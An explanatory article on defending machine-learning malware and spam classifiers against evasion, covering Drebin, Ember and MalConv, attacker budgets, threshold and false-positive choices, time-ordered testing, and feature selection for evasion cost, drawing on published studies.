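# Defenses for robust security classifiers and what they achieved

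## How security classifiers work and what an attacker can change

A security classifier is a learned model that labels a file, app, document or message as malicious or benign. Spam filters were an early example, and researchers have since built similar models for Windows programs, Android apps, PDF documents and phishing pages. The older method is the signature, a pattern that an analyst writes to match a known piece of malware. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out that signatures take labor to write and match little beyond their original target. They also cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to one machine, so most software is new to whoever inspects it. A learned model derives a general rule from many labeled examples and applies it to files that no analyst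 has examined.

Standard machine learning methods assume that the samples a model classifies in use resemble its training data. Malware authors have an incentive to break that assumption. Evasion means changing a malicious sample after the model is trained so that the model labels it benign. A robust classifier keeps detecting malware despite such changes.

### One app through a detector

Drebin, an Android malware detector, is a good running example because its model is simple enough to follow by hand. It also has the largest family of successors that share one set of features, according to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues presented the original design in *DREBIN* (2014).

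Drebin reads two parts of an Android app's zip archive: the manifest, which declares what the app needs from the phone, and the compiled code. It extracts four sets of strings from the manifest: the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for (such as the notice that the phone has started up). It extracts four more from the code: calls to functions that Android guards with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses.

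Arp and colleagues found roughly 545,000 different strings in their collection of apps. Each app's feature vector is a list of numbers with one position for each string, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. This vector is the model's only input, and it omits everything else about the app, including the order of the code and whether a given line ever runs.

Training then gives every string *s* a weight *w*<sub>s</sub>. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the flat boundary separating malicious from benign training samples by the widest margin. The score of a new app *x* is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

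f(x) = Σ w<sub>s</sub>, over all strings s in x

If f(x) exceeds a threshold *t*, the classifier labels the input malicious; otherwise, it labels it benign. A lower threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms.

FakeInstaller is a malware family that hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to expensive numbers. The five strings that add most to its malware score are a call that sends a text message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84), the telephone hardware (0.57), a second, permission-guarded sending call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). Together they add 3.55. The app's other strings raise or lower the total. Strings typical of benign apps have negative weights, and enough of them can bring the total below the threshold even if all five of the strings above remain.

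Drebin did well when nobody was attacking it. Arp and colleagues tested it on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, and measured a detection rate of 94% (the share of malicious samples flagged) at a false-positive rate of 1% (the share of benign samples wrongly flagged). Drebin outperformed nine of the ten antivirus scanners in the comparison. The one large malware family it could not detect reliably, Gappusin, mainly downloads other malware and so contains few suspicious strings of its own.

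### Windows programs

For Windows programs, the common starting point is Ember, a public dataset that comes with a method for turning a program into numbers. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released the first version, with features from 1.1 million files. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method, which produces 2,568 numbers per file. Some give the file size, how often each byte value occurs, and how random the bytes look. Others record fields from the program's headers, the sizes of its sections, its digital signature, the presence of 76 informative strings or string patterns, and 88 kinds of error or warning that arise when software tries to parse the file. The usual classifier is a set of boosted decision trees, a long series of small yes/no trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Joyce and colleagues trained one on 52 weeks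 of files in six formats, the majority of them Windows programs, and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It detected 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

That figure somewhat overstates the model's performance. The same group collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had flagged at first. On a mixture of these and benign test files, the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.572, against 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of the drop occurs because this measure tends to fall when malware is rarer, and malware makes up about 2% of the mixture but half of the ordinary set. Rarity can't explain the whole drop, though, because the model scored 0.899 when the same benign files were mixed with even fewer malicious ones, 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data.

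Byte-level models read a program's raw bytes, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter. The best known is MalConv, which *Evaluating Ensemble and Deep Learning Models for Static Malware Detection* (2025) lists as a convolutional network (a neural network that slides small pattern detectors along its input) over raw Windows program files. In Anderson and Roth's comparison, untuned boosted trees on Ember features outperformed MalConv. Bytes the program never uses can also influence a byte-level model's score.

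The labels used to compute these numbers come mostly from antivirus products. Arp and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten scanners flagged it. Joyce and colleagues required five unrelated products to flag a file, and discarded files without a clear verdict. Raff and Nicholas warn that discarding unclear cases inflates measured accuracy, because they are often the hardest to classify.

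### Static and dynamic analysis

Drebin, Ember and MalConv all use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file, usually in a virtual machine, and records what it does, such as the system functions it calls, the files it creates and the network connections it opens. This gives more direct evidence of the program's purpose, though a program may behave differently from one run or environment to the next.

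Dynamic analysis also takes far more computing resources than static analysis. Drebin, a static detector, needed 750 milliseconds per app on a desktop computer of its day, enough to scan 100,000 apps in less than a day, and about 10 seconds on a phone. Arp and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that ran a synchronized copy of each phone on a server, which they judged infeasible for millions of phones. Herzog and colleagues describe static detection as a first line of defense that takes little enough computation to apply to everything.

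Static analysis misses code that an app downloads or decrypts only at run time. Drebin partly compensates by recording the calls that load or decrypt hidden code. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that such traces are a good reason to run dynamic analysis on the app. The static model then doesn't have to decide every case, but it does have to flag the apps that need a closer look, so an attacker who leaves no obvious trace evades both stages.

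### What an attacker can change

The author of a malicious program is limited to realizable changes, which are changes that can be made to the real sample while keeping its malicious function. Herzog and colleagues adopt four conditions for such changes from earlier work on Android. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do what it did before, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any cleaning that the defender applies before extracting features.

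Adding content usually meets these conditions more easily than removing it. Demontis and colleagues observe that an attacker can add permissions to an Android manifest, or add strings to the feature vector through code that never runs, without disturbing what the app already does. By contrast, an app that makes money by sending text messages cannot drop the permission to send them. Its author can disguise a function call, but the disguise tends to bring in other suspicious-looking calls, and one mistake can cause Android's integrity checks to shut the app down.

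This is why researchers pay attention to additive attacks, which only add content to a sample. In Drebin's terms, every string present before the attack is still present after it. A defender can make additions harder by extracting features only from code that the program can reach. The attacker must then alter code that actually runs, where errors are easier to make. Attackers can also remove or disguise content, so a defense against additive attacks covers a large part of the problem but not all of it.

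Someone studying attacks can also edit the feature vector directly, flipping a 0 to a 1, but often no app has the resulting vector. Drebin's set of *used* permissions, for example, contains only permissions that the app both requests and exercises through a function call, so no app can have a vector that marks a permission as used but not requested. Real additions also tend to change several features at once, because code transplanted from a benign app brings all its strings with it, including some the attacker doesn't want. Byte-level models have a similar problem, since any sequence of bytes is a file but very few sequences are working programs. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat attacks on the vector as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, and run their own tests with changes that respect the four conditions.

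### What an attacker knows and can spend

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Many realistic attackers fall in between. For example, an attacker might know which features a detector uses and train a substitute model on similar data.

Attackers can evade a detector much more easily if they know how it works. Demontis and colleagues ran Android malware through a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying, with no particular detector in mind. Detection at 1% false positives never fell below 90%, even though the heaviest setting encrypted most of an app's code. They then simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge of a standard Drebin model, and detection fell to 60% after changes to two features. They concede that such an attacker is unlikely in practice, but this white-box test is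 useful because it bounds the damage that less informed attackers can do with the same kinds of change.

The other limit is the attack budget, which caps how much an attacker may change or how often the attacker may query the model. Demontis and colleagues measure it by the number of altered features. Herzog and colleagues allow up to 100 transplanted pieces of benign code per app. An evaluation has to assume some limit, because with enough changes a malicious app's feature vector becomes nearly indistinguishable from a benign one. Demontis and colleagues see no hope at that point for any learning method that relies on those features. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little without a stated budget.

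### The good-word attack

Additive attacks predate Android. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 labeled Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. Naive Bayes weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, while maximum entropy fits all the weights jointly to separate the two classes. Both filters compare a sum of weights with a threshold, as Drebin later did.

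The table shows how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the previously blocked spam through, and how many test messages it took to find those words.

| Attacker | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Queries, until enough good words turn up | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Queries, searching for the best words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

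Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become a sign of spam. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter in normal use, but it was much easier to defeat for an attacker who could send queries. It placed very large weights on some words, so finding those words helped the attacker most. Both filters ran at a false-positive rate of 10%, far higher than a mail service would want, but Lowd and Meek report that the filters were even more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%.

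*Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek from the same year, gave each feature its own cost of change and dropped the then-common assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Researchers therefore considered attack budgets and black-box attackers almost from the start.

Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining was effective. Filters retrained on padded spam returned to roughly their original performance, with or without the attack. But the retest used the same word lists rather than having the attacker search for new ones. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can search.

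### Where a defender can act

Retraining changes the training data, and a defender can go further by generating attacked samples in advance instead of waiting for them to arrive. Defenders can also change the features and the model. Before training, they can choose features that an attacker cannot alter without breaking the program or making a great effort. They can also cap the size of every weight in the model, as the Drebin variant Sec-SVM does, so that two or three strings cannot determine the verdict, or forbid negative weights so that adding content can never lower the score.

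For some models, a defender can prove that no change within a stated set will alter a given decision, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. A defender can also combine several models by having them vote or by running them in sequence, with a fast static filter passing doubtful files to a slower dynamic one. Attacks may also leave evidence, such as code that nothing calls, an odd combination of features, or thousands of nearly identical messages from an attacker who has to learn by querying the filter.

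## Deciding what the classifier must withstand and how to measure it

A defender who changes a classifier's features, model or training data needs to know whether the change helped. Before testing, the defender specifies which changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker can use, then chooses a tolerable false-positive rate. The defender uses clean data to set the detection threshold that gives this rate, and keeps the threshold fixed during the attack.

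### Stating the attack

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a successful attack as one that alters malware so that it is detected at a lower rate than the originals. Each altered program must still work, and its distance from the original, measured as a normalized count of edits, must not exceed a set limit. This definition covers the allowed changes and the budget, but the tester still has to specify what the attacker knows. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends white-box attacks where possible, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

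A test at one attack budget doesn't show how detection changes at other budgets. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors and plotted detection against the number of bytes the attacker changed. The attacks ranged from rewriting an old part of the file header to injecting megabytes of content from benign programs, with at most 500 queries per sample. The area under the curve, scaled so that 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for boosted trees on Ember features and 0.18 for MalConv. A network that reads programs as images scored 0.01 because even the smallest changes defeated it.

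The area under the curve leaves out some of what the curve shows. BBDnn, another byte-level network, scored 0.79, almost the same as the trees, but it outperformed them only after the attacker had injected a few megabytes. A defender who expects attackers to keep their files small should therefore look at the left end of the curve.

### Choosing a false-positive rate

The right false-positive rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined files that are malicious. Suppose a service checks 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Its classifier detects 90% of the malware, or 900 of the 1,000 malicious files. The false-positive rate determines how many of the 999,000 benign files it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious.

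| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Malware caught a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 900 | 90% |

In general, if a share *p* of files is malicious, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then:

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 malicious files at a 1% false-positive rate, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

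Arp, Quiring and colleagues make the same point with a milder example. If there are 100 benign samples for each malicious one, a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. Its ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, still looks excellent because neither rate depends on how rare attacks are.

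Base rates differ widely between settings. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware, ranging from about 6% to 16.3%. They also cite work in which most program downloads are malware. At a base rate of 10%, the hypothetical classifier, with a false positive rate of 1%, would have a precision of 91%. So the same model could be adequate for screening an app collection but nearly useless as an automatic blocker on office computers.

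Many published evaluations use false-positive rates around 1%. The original Drebin and EMBER2024 results use that rate, as do the six models in *EXE-Bench* whose thresholds could be set. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) report results at 0.5%, 1% and 2% in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* They call these rates typical for malware detectors but name no product that uses them. In the invented service, even 0.5% would mean 4,995 false alarms a day and a precision of 15%. A classifier at that setting could choose files for a second check but could hardly block them by itself. Lower rates are possible, at least in the laboratory. Ponte and colleagues found the boosted trees almost perfect at 0.1% on test files from the same collection as the training data.

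### Setting the threshold before the attack

The defender sets the threshold by scoring benign files not used in training and picking the value that only the chosen share of them exceeds. A low false-alarm rate requires a large set of files. With 2,000 benign files, a rate of 0.1% allows two false alarms, so the threshold depends on the scores of a few unusual files.

A common mistake is to choose the threshold on the test data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues give the example of network intrusion detectors, where researchers may pick a convenient threshold from the test set's ROC curve. Real traffic is so varied that an operator may be unable to find the same operating point in practice. The mistake can do more damage in a robustness test, because someone who has seen the attacked samples can lower the threshold until the classifier catches them again, and the results may omit the extra false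 alarms.

Readers can check whether the model and threshold stayed fixed by comparing the false-positive rate on ordinary benign files before and after the attack. An evasion attack changes only malicious files, so the two rates should be identical. If they differ, the model or threshold has changed, and if a paper omits either rate, readers can't tell. ROC curves drawn on attacked samples have a similar weakness because they include thresholds that the defender would not have chosen in advance.

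Salman and colleagues define a separate post-attack false-positive rate by applying the attacker's changes to benign programs as well. This rate measures whether the detector now flags any program altered in that way. It is also worth reporting because honest developers compress and scramble their code too.

Some models can't be set to a chosen false-positive rate. In *EXE-Bench*, 24 of the 30 detectors classify by a majority vote that comes with a proof of robustness, and Ponte and colleagues didn't adjust the vote threshold because doing so might invalidate the proof. Those detectors therefore ran at the false-positive rates they already had, and their scores are not strictly comparable with those of models held to 1%.

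### Why attack success rate alone misleads

Attack success rate counts only the samples that a classifier detected before the attack, so a classifier that detects little can still do well on it. In a hypothetical comparison, detectors A and B have the same false-positive rate. Detector A catches 95% of unaltered malware, but attackers can modify 80% of those samples to evade it. Detector B catches 70%, and no attack works against it. B has the better attack success rate, 0% compared with 80% for A, even though it detects less unaltered malware.

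Which one catches more malware depends on how much of the malware its authors have altered. If that share is *q*, the detection rates are:

A: 0.95 × (1 − 0.80q) = 0.95 − 0.76q

B: 0.70

The two detection rates are equal when q = 0.25/0.76 = 25/76, or about a third. Below that, A detects more. If every sample is attacked, A's detection rate drops to 19% and B is far better.

The defender rarely knows *q*, and it isn't constant, because attackers have more reason to alter their files once they learn that doing so works. A sensible report therefore gives detection rates on unaltered and attacked malware, both as shares of all malware and at the same threshold, so that readers can apply their own estimate of *q*.

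The problem also occurs in real results. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model with the lowest attack success rate on altered programs (3.2%) detected only 31.3% of unaltered malware. The undefended model detected 70.3%, with an attack success rate of 12.9%.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between models because each model detects a different set of samples, which gives each rate a different denominator. Li and colleagues solve this by attacking only the malware that all nine of their models detect. The comparison is then fair, but the remaining samples are mostly easy to detect and sometimes few. For September 2024, 54 samples remained at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 317 at 2%.

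### How results change with the operating point

Li and colleagues studied a Windows malware detector that its operators retrain every month to keep up with new malware. One of their white-box attacks made small, bounded changes to the model's numeric inputs. Against one defended version, it succeeded on average 40% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. How strong the defense appears therefore depends heavily on which false-positive rate is reported.

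The direction makes sense because a lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so a detected sample's score has to fall less before the sample escapes detection. The samples also change between operating points, which may account for some of the difference.

The choice of defense also depended on the operating point. Among the models trained against the stronger version of this attack, one detected the most unaltered malware at 0.5% and 1%, and another did at 2%. When the attack altered actual programs instead, nearly all the models trained on the number-changing attack did no better than the undefended one at 1% and 2%. Li and colleagues do not make this claim for 0.5%. Their main conclusion, that no single defense protected against both attacks, draws on results from all three operating points, but a defender who needs 0.1% would still have to rerun the test.

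### Accuracy and F1

Many papers give a single summary figure instead of detection at a fixed false-positive rate. The simplest is accuracy, the share of all files labeled correctly. Arp, Quiring and colleagues trained a classifier on Drebin's features with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, while the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy changed little because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one, so even a model that labeled everything benign would score 91%.

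F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, takes missed malware more seriously. But it includes precision, so it changes with the share of malware in the test set even when the classifier does not. For the invented classifier with 90% detection and 1% false positives, the figures would be:

| Malware in the test set | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.90 |
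| 0.1% | 8% | 0.15 |

Kan and colleagues observed this effect with a version of Drebin trained on data that was 90% malware. They removed benign apps from the test set, which raised its malware share from 10% to 90%, and F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.80. The malware in the test set and the share of it that the model detected stayed the same. An F1 score with no stated malware share or false-positive rate is therefore of little use to an operator.

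### Testing in time order

Both malware and benign programs change over time. Raff and Nicholas attribute the drift in benign Windows files to new compilers, changes in the operating system's functions, and libraries that go in and out of use. Malware drifts faster because malware writers are trying to avoid detection. Randomly splitting a collection into training and test files puts samples from every period into both sets, so the model trains on relatives of the malware it is tested on, including families that would have been unknown when a deployed model was trained.

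Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in the original *TESSERACT* that this practice, along with unrealistic shares of malware, had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99. Kan and colleagues set out three rules:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The benign and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the model may learn to recognize, say, an outdated version of Android.
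- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in real use.

They applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Removing knowledge of the future explains only part of this gap, because the time-ordered models also had much less training data and went four years without retraining, which few operators would allow.

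Windows malware detectors also perform worse on newer files. Ponte and colleagues trained their models on files from 2017 or earlier, set the threshold at 1% false positives where they could, and kept it for files dated 2019 to 2022. MalConv and the boosted trees both had an F1 of 0.99 on the first test set, but on the newer files MalConv's fell to 0.52 and the boosted trees' to 0.78. The first test set alone would not have shown this difference. But the newer files came from a different collection, and their dates came from a field that malware authors can forge, so time may not explain the whole drop.

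The result from a single time-ordered split can still depend on which years it covers. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained Android classifiers on one year and tested them on the next, for each year from 2014 to 2017. On one of their two datasets, Drebin's F1 averaged over the test year was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, which uses the graph of an app's function calls, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. MalScan scored higher only on the last split, so testing on that split alone would have made it look like the better detector. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and the spread over several such splits.

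Drift also affects the false-positive rate. On the same dataset, Chow and colleagues found that classifiers trained on 2014 apps had widely varying false-positive rates over the next four years. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate may therefore produce a different rate a year later, so the operator has to check it against recent benign files. The threshold can still stay fixed during an attack, because the operator recalibrates on clean files before the test begins. Li and colleagues had no dates for their benign files and assumed that these do not drift, so their results may miss this effect.

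Some classifiers can pass uncertain files to an analyst instead of labeling them. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes AURORA, a framework that tests whether such a classifier's confidence remains reliable under drift and whether its performance and rejection rate stay stable. Among recent attack papers, *REPLICANT* (2026) follows the realistic settings, with 379,680 attack evaluations on Android detectors, time-ordered testing and about 10% malware. That percentage may be out of date, as Chow and colleagues note that it rests on a 2019 estimate and that a better one would need help from industry.

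### Where the samples come from

A classifier can also score well by recognizing where a file came from. In the experiment with malicious apps from Chinese markets, Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app. Chow and colleagues tested the effect directly by training Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other markets. It reached an F1 of 0.90 on a test set with the same composition. F1 fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources, so that the benign apps came from the other markets and the malware from Google Play.

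Benign Windows programs are harder to collect than malware, and researchers often take them from a fresh installation of Windows. Raff and Nicholas report that models trained this way learn to classify files containing the string "Microsoft Windows" as benign and everything else as malware. Li and colleagues took their 16,000 benign files from clean Windows installations and commonly used applications. The applications add some variety, but the false-positive rates could still be higher on the software people actually run.

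Discarding files with unclear labels makes a test easier too. Chow and colleagues calculate that requiring at least four antivirus scanners to flag an app removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one scanner flagged in AndroZoo, a large public collection of apps. When they rebuilt one dataset with a minimum of two scanners instead of 15, the best classifier's time-averaged F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Arp, Quiring and colleagues advise keeping samples with uncertain labels in the test set.

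These errors are common even in good venues. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten pitfalls they had identified in every paper. Unrepresentative data was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Chow and colleagues found that 40 of the 42 Android datasets they examined violated at least three of the five recommendations they made.

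### Samples that no longer run

An altered sample counts as an evasion only if it still works as malware. If the changes have broken the program, the file is harmless and the label "benign" is arguably correct, so counting it as an evasion makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Ponte and colleagues left one published attack out of *EXE-Bench* because it is known to corrupt samples. They also attacked only programs that had not been compressed or scrambled, since altering such files risks breaking them. Their robustness results therefore don't cover compressed or scrambled files, which are common among real malware.

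Attacks that change only the feature vector do not produce a program. Against Li and colleagues' undefended model, such an attack succeeded every time, while an attack that altered real programs succeeded about 13% of the time. This is partly because the first attacker saw the whole model and the second saw only its scores. Still, the first result alone is a poor guide to the risk from working malware.

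Testers can check whether an altered program still works by running the original and altered versions in isolation and comparing what they do. A test report should state how many altered samples passed this check. If it gives an attack success rate without that count, some of the reported evasions may be broken files.

### Attacks that ignore the defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense being tested. A defense tested only against other attacks may appear to work merely because they were not designed to defeat it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that more than half of the papers they reviewed made at least partly inadequate assumptions about the attacker, and they consider testing against an adaptive attacker necessary in most cases.

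In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues tested the 24 detectors with robustness proofs on samples prepared against other models, because attacking these detectors directly took too much computation. The results probably overstate the detectors' robustness, since Salman and colleagues found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally less effective against others. Even with this easier test, every version of BBDnn with a proof resisted the attacks less well than BBDnn without one, so a fairer test would be unlikely to reverse that result.

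BBDnn's score also needs some caution, because the model reads only about 100 KB of each file and much of the content injected by the largest attacks fell outside that part. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the model an advantage. It may have withstood megabytes of added content partly because it didn't read much of that content.

Testing a classifier only against the attack used in training can also miss a weakness. Li and colleagues trained one model against small changes to its input numbers, and attacks of that size then succeeded 2% to 5% of the time. When the attacker could make changes four times as large, the success rate averaged 70% at a false-positive rate of 2%. A tester can catch this by allowing larger changes than those used in training and by trying at least one different kind of attack, adapted to the defense.

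## Choosing features that are costly to change

An attacker can only influence a classifier through the features it uses, so a defender can make evasion harder by choosing features that are hard to change. Developers usually start with far more features than they need and keep a subset, which is called feature selection. A smaller set takes less computation and makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. The usual methods keep the features that best separate malicious from benign training samples, regardless of how easily an attacker could change them.

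### Why a smaller set can make evasion easier

When a model has few features, each one has more influence on the score, so an attacker may need fewer changes. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, using neural networks trained on Drebin's data. Their white-box attacker could add up to 20 features to an app's manifest, and succeeded about 62% of the time against the network with all the features. They then kept only the features that carried the most information about the label. With 250 to 1,600 of these, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed about 12.5 additions on average, compared with about 15 against the full network. However, a network with 1,700 features resisted about as well as the full one.

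The worst result, a 99% attack success rate, came from a network that used only manifest features. This was probably because the attacker could alter only the manifest, and the restriction had removed every feature outside it. The network still had 233,727 features, so a shortage can't explain the result, and a defender's choice of features can matter more than their number.

Attackers can also replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, trained four kinds of spam filter using 5 to 1,000 word features and simulated spammers who swapped words for slightly misspelled versions. The filters reached their lowest error with more features under attack than on ordinary mail. The simplest remedy was to group interchangeable words and give each group one feature, so that swapping words within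 a group doesn't change the filter's input. This made the filters significantly harder to evade, but it only works if the defender lists the right substitutes.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the claim that smaller feature sets are less secure. They argue that comparisons should use the share of features changed. Changing 5 features out of 50 alters 10% of them, while changing 15 out of 500 alters only 3%. In their experiments with linear models, attacked samples were easier to distinguish from genuine ones when the model had fewer features, though accuracy could fall.

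The two positions are compatible. A spammer who has to edit words cares about the number of edits, so a small set helps the spammer if nothing else examines the message. The share matters more to a defender who also runs a detector for unusual samples.

### Selecting for evasion cost as well as accuracy

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, add the cost of evasion to the selection criterion. Their method looks for the set θ of exactly *m* features that maximizes:

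G(θ) + λ · S(θ)

G is the classifier's estimated accuracy when nobody is attacking it. S is the smallest number of changes that makes the classifier label a malicious sample benign, averaged over the malicious samples. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for a higher S. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary feature selection.

Suppose one candidate set gives 98% accuracy and takes 4 changes to evade, while another gives 97% and takes 8. The method first divides λ by the largest S among the candidates, which is 8 here. With λ = 0.5, the first set scores 0.98 + 0.5 × 4/8 = 1.23 and the second scores 0.97 + 0.5 × 8/8 = 1.47, so the method picks the second.

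There are too many possible feature sets to try them all, so the search adds or removes one feature at a time. Forward selection starts with no features. In each round, it tries adding each remaining feature, trains a classifier, estimates G and S on held-out parts of the training data, and keeps the feature with the best total. Backward elimination starts with every feature and removes one per round.

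Estimating S requires simulating an attack on each of these classifiers, which makes the search slow. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evenness of a linear model's weights could serve as a faster substitute, since an attacker should need more changes when no single weight is large. Across 200 linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with S.

They tested forward selection on a linear spam filter, starting from 500 words. They chose λ = 0.5 after deciding to accept a loss of at most one percentage point in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. With sets of 100 to 400 words, ordinary and adversary-aware selection did not differ significantly on unaltered spam. Once the attacker could change words, the adversary-aware filter always detected significantly more spam than the ordinary one. But an attacker who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every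 time by changing up to 20 words, even after practicing only on a substitute filter trained on 500 emails.

The PDF test used backward elimination, a nonlinear model and counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. Each of the ten runs had only 500 training files, and the results varied more. Few differences were statistically significant against an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker with a substitute model, adversary-aware selection was significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 features if the attacker could add more than three keywords.

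In the PDF test, the method mostly selected features with higher values in malicious files than in benign ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower these values to benign levels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a much faster procedure could give priority to features with low values in benign files, without simulating attacks.

### Features that the malware needs

Malware stops working if attackers change certain features. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function. They looked for such features in malicious PDF documents.

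A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, such as pages, fonts and scripts. The detector SL2013 records which of 6,087 structural paths a document contains, where a path is the shortest route from the document's root to an object. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same meaning and has 961 features. PDFRate uses a document's content and metadata instead. Tong and colleagues worked with 135 of its features.

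They found the conserved features by changing working malware and running it:

1. Delete the objects behind one path and open the new file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behavior. If the file still acts maliciously, the path is not conserved.
2. For each remaining path, put an object from a benign file in place of the original and run the file again. The path is conserved only if this also stops the malicious behavior.
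3. Combine the results from many files. Drop a path, and any paths that depend on it, if the number of files that can do without it is at least three times the number that need it.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for a version of PDFRate with binary features. Several concern JavaScript, but they also include the path to the document's pages, which benign documents have too.

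Ordinary statistical selection would have missed most of these features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of those were conserved features, and they had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. Training data reflects attackers' habits as well as their needs. A missing author name, for example, may be a good sign of malware only because attackers haven't bothered to fill one in.

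### An example with five features

An invented dataset contains 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign PDFs. The malware needs two features, a script and an action that runs when the file is opened. Its author can freely add a title and remove a damaged index and the name of an old hacking tool.

| Files | Number | Action | Script | Title | Damaged index | Tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless malware | 900 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
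| Tidier malware | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary documents | 960 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactive forms with a title | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactive forms without a title | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting features for accuracy alone would keep the title and could discard the rest. A rule that flags every file without a title catches all the malware and wrongly flags only four benign forms. No rule that uses all five features can do better, because the tidier malware and those four forms have identical feature vectors. But the attacker can evade the rule by adding a title.

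Selection for evasion cost keeps the action and the script. The classifier then flags any file that has both.

| Features kept | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Detection before attack | Detection after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 99.8% | 0.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Title only | 99.8% | 0.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Action and script | 98.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% |

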